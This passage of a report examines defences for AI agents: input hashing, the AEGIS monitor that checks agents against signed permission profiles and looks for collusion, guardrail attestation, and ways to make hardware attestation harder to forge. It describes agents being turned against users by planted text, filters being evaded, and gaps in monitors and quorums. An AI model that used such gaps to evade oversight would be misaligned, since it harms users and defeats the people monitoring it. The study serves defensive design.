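Here *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the inputs from outside and *M* is a hashing function. A more privileged part of the system computes *E*, so an attacker who takes over the program can't alter the record. The user computes *E* herself from the inputs she knows she sent. If the two values differ, the program also received other inputs, and she discards its answer. If they match, any remaining fault came from her own inputs, which Huang and colleagues treat as a reliability problem rather than a security one.

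The added running time was small in most tests. It was 0.47 per cent for training a small GPT-2 language model and 0.29 to 1.38 per cent for common database commands. For one small image model, it varied with the number of inputs per batch and reached 18.3 per cent.

The main restriction is that the verifier must know what the inputs should be. If a memory database receives notes from only one user, she could confirm that it had processed her notes and nothing else. The purchasing agent is much harder to verify this way, because nobody can list in advance the web pages and supplier replies it will read. Even a complete list would include the brochure as a legitimate input. An ordinary program may only crash when a legitimate input triggers a bug, but a language model may follow instructions in a legitimate page.

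### Attesting what the agent does

Another approach is to check the agent's actions against the job it was given. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Attestation is All You Need* with AEGIS, a system for agents on the large shared computers that scientists use. They are concerned that planted text could turn an agent against its user. Identity checks wouldn't stop that agent, because its credentials would still be valid.

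Each agent starts with a signed profile of permitted behaviour, which covers the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its limits on time and memory, and the projects between which it may move data. AEGIS then repeats the following cycle:

1. A monitor on each computer records when the agent opens files, connects to the network, sends data or starts programs.
2. Every second, by default, it signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
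3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for signs of collusion, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.
4. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the agent, removes its access to files, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The median detection delay was about half a second, during which the agent sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. Simpler defences detected at most two of the four kinds. AEGIS raised no alarms during six ordinary workflows with 42 harmless actions. The central verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time, but opening and reading files took roughly a quarter longer in tests that did nothing else.

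AEGIS was tested on four attacks and six workflows, all chosen by its designers, so the results are weak evidence about other settings. In a controlled version of the test, it missed one of the four attacks unless it also searched for known patterns of planted instructions. Half a second is long enough to leak a password or place an order, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS responds to a violation without preventing its first step. They also stress that the guarantee depends on the profile. If the purchasing agent orders from every supplier through one website, a monitor that tracks only files and connections could not distinguish an order to C from an order to B, so the agent's profile would need rules about the payee.

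AEGIS provides a different kind of attestation from a processor's signed report. Li and colleagues assume that the site's own administrators are honest and control the verifier. AEGIS would therefore be better suited to a company that wants to monitor its own agents than to one that distrusts its vendor.

Proof-of-Guardrail applies hardware attestation to a narrower claim, that a particular safety filter ran on an agent's output. This doesn't show that the output is safe, because the filter may miss harmful text, and a developer who knows exactly how it works may be able to write an agent that gets past it.

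### Four ways to make forgery harder

The most developed defence against the physical attacks is to prove who has custody of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) presents a design for this, with working software. An organisation that guards its servers well signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the processor in the report has this certificate. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home fails the second check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to a processor that the organisation has not certified. The check adds about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

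Sakurai compares this with several alternatives:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Works only on SEV-SNP and is meant for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote |
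| Proof of Cloud | An alliance that keeps a joint registry | Needs costly inspections and a majority vote |

*Mind the Gap*, by the designers of the third scheme, argues that users need two roots of trust, the chip's manufacturer and the data-centre operator. All these schemes help the purchasing company if its vendor rents servers from a well-guarded provider. If the vendor owns the server, the certificate shows only that the machine is in the hands of the vendor, the party under suspicion. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers.

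A company could require matching reports from processors by different makers. This would protect it against a flaw confined to one product, like the one in AMD's EPYC Milan. It would help less against physical attacks, because Battering RAM and TEE.fail each worked on both Intel and AMD machines, and someone who owned both servers could open them both.

Running replicas under different operators protects better against a dishonest owner, provided the agreement rules account for stolen keys. Nimble requires only a majority, so with five members, two groups of three can share only one member. An attacker who controls that member can use it with two honest members to confirm the latest supplier file, then with the other two, which have not yet received the update, to confirm the file from May. Requiring four signatures out of five, as in the log witness example, would force the attacker to control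 three operators' machines, but the ledger would stall more easily.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one is useful. If the agent's credentials expire every hour and the machine must pass attestation to renew them, a maintenance worker who copies a credential once loses access within an hour. But an owner who has extracted the machine's attestation key can forge the evidence for every renewal. If the maker replaces that key, the owner can repeat the attack to extract the new one.

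### Higher cost or false assurance

Attestation makes tampering harder even though it can fail. An administrator can edit the supplier file on an ordinary server in seconds, but would need an undiscovered flaw or physical access to the hardware to do so on a patched confidential virtual machine in someone else's data centre. Google's reviews have removed some of those flaws, and Google found no sign that attackers had used the ones in TDX 1.5. The added difficulty is a substantial gain for a company whose main worry is a careless or dishonest employee at its vendor.

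Critics reply that a forged report looks exactly like a genuine one, so customers will trust it fully while they are being deceived. Chuang and colleagues showed that this concern applies to services in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, relied on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating while it handled millions of dollars a month. A malicious operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. The harm is greatest if customers drop other safeguards because they have attestation.

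The case for attestation is weaker when the machine's owner is also the likely attacker, because the equipment for an attack costs only $50 to $1,000, which is little compared with the value of a single fraudulent order for valves. A company in that situation would do better to treat an attestation report as one piece of evidence and keep the final check on payments outside the vendor's control.

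To measure how much attestation adds, testers could ask independent teams to alter a hosted agent's memory without the customer noticing, first with administrator access and then with an hour of unsupervised physical access to the server. They would repeat the attacks with and without attestation, proof of ownership and an outside log, and record the time, cost and success rate. If attestation greatly reduced the administrators' success rate, and proof of ownership did the same for outsiders with their own hardware, the argument from cost would be much stronger.

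Experiments can't show how often operators cheat in practice. Chip makers and cloud providers could help by publishing how many attestation keys they have revoked and why, and by checking whether any processor's key is being used in more than one place. A low count would still be weak evidence that cheating is rare, since these attacks may leave no trace. Whether attestation gives false assurance also depends on whether customers drop other checks after adopting it, which researchers could study by asking them which checks they have stopped.
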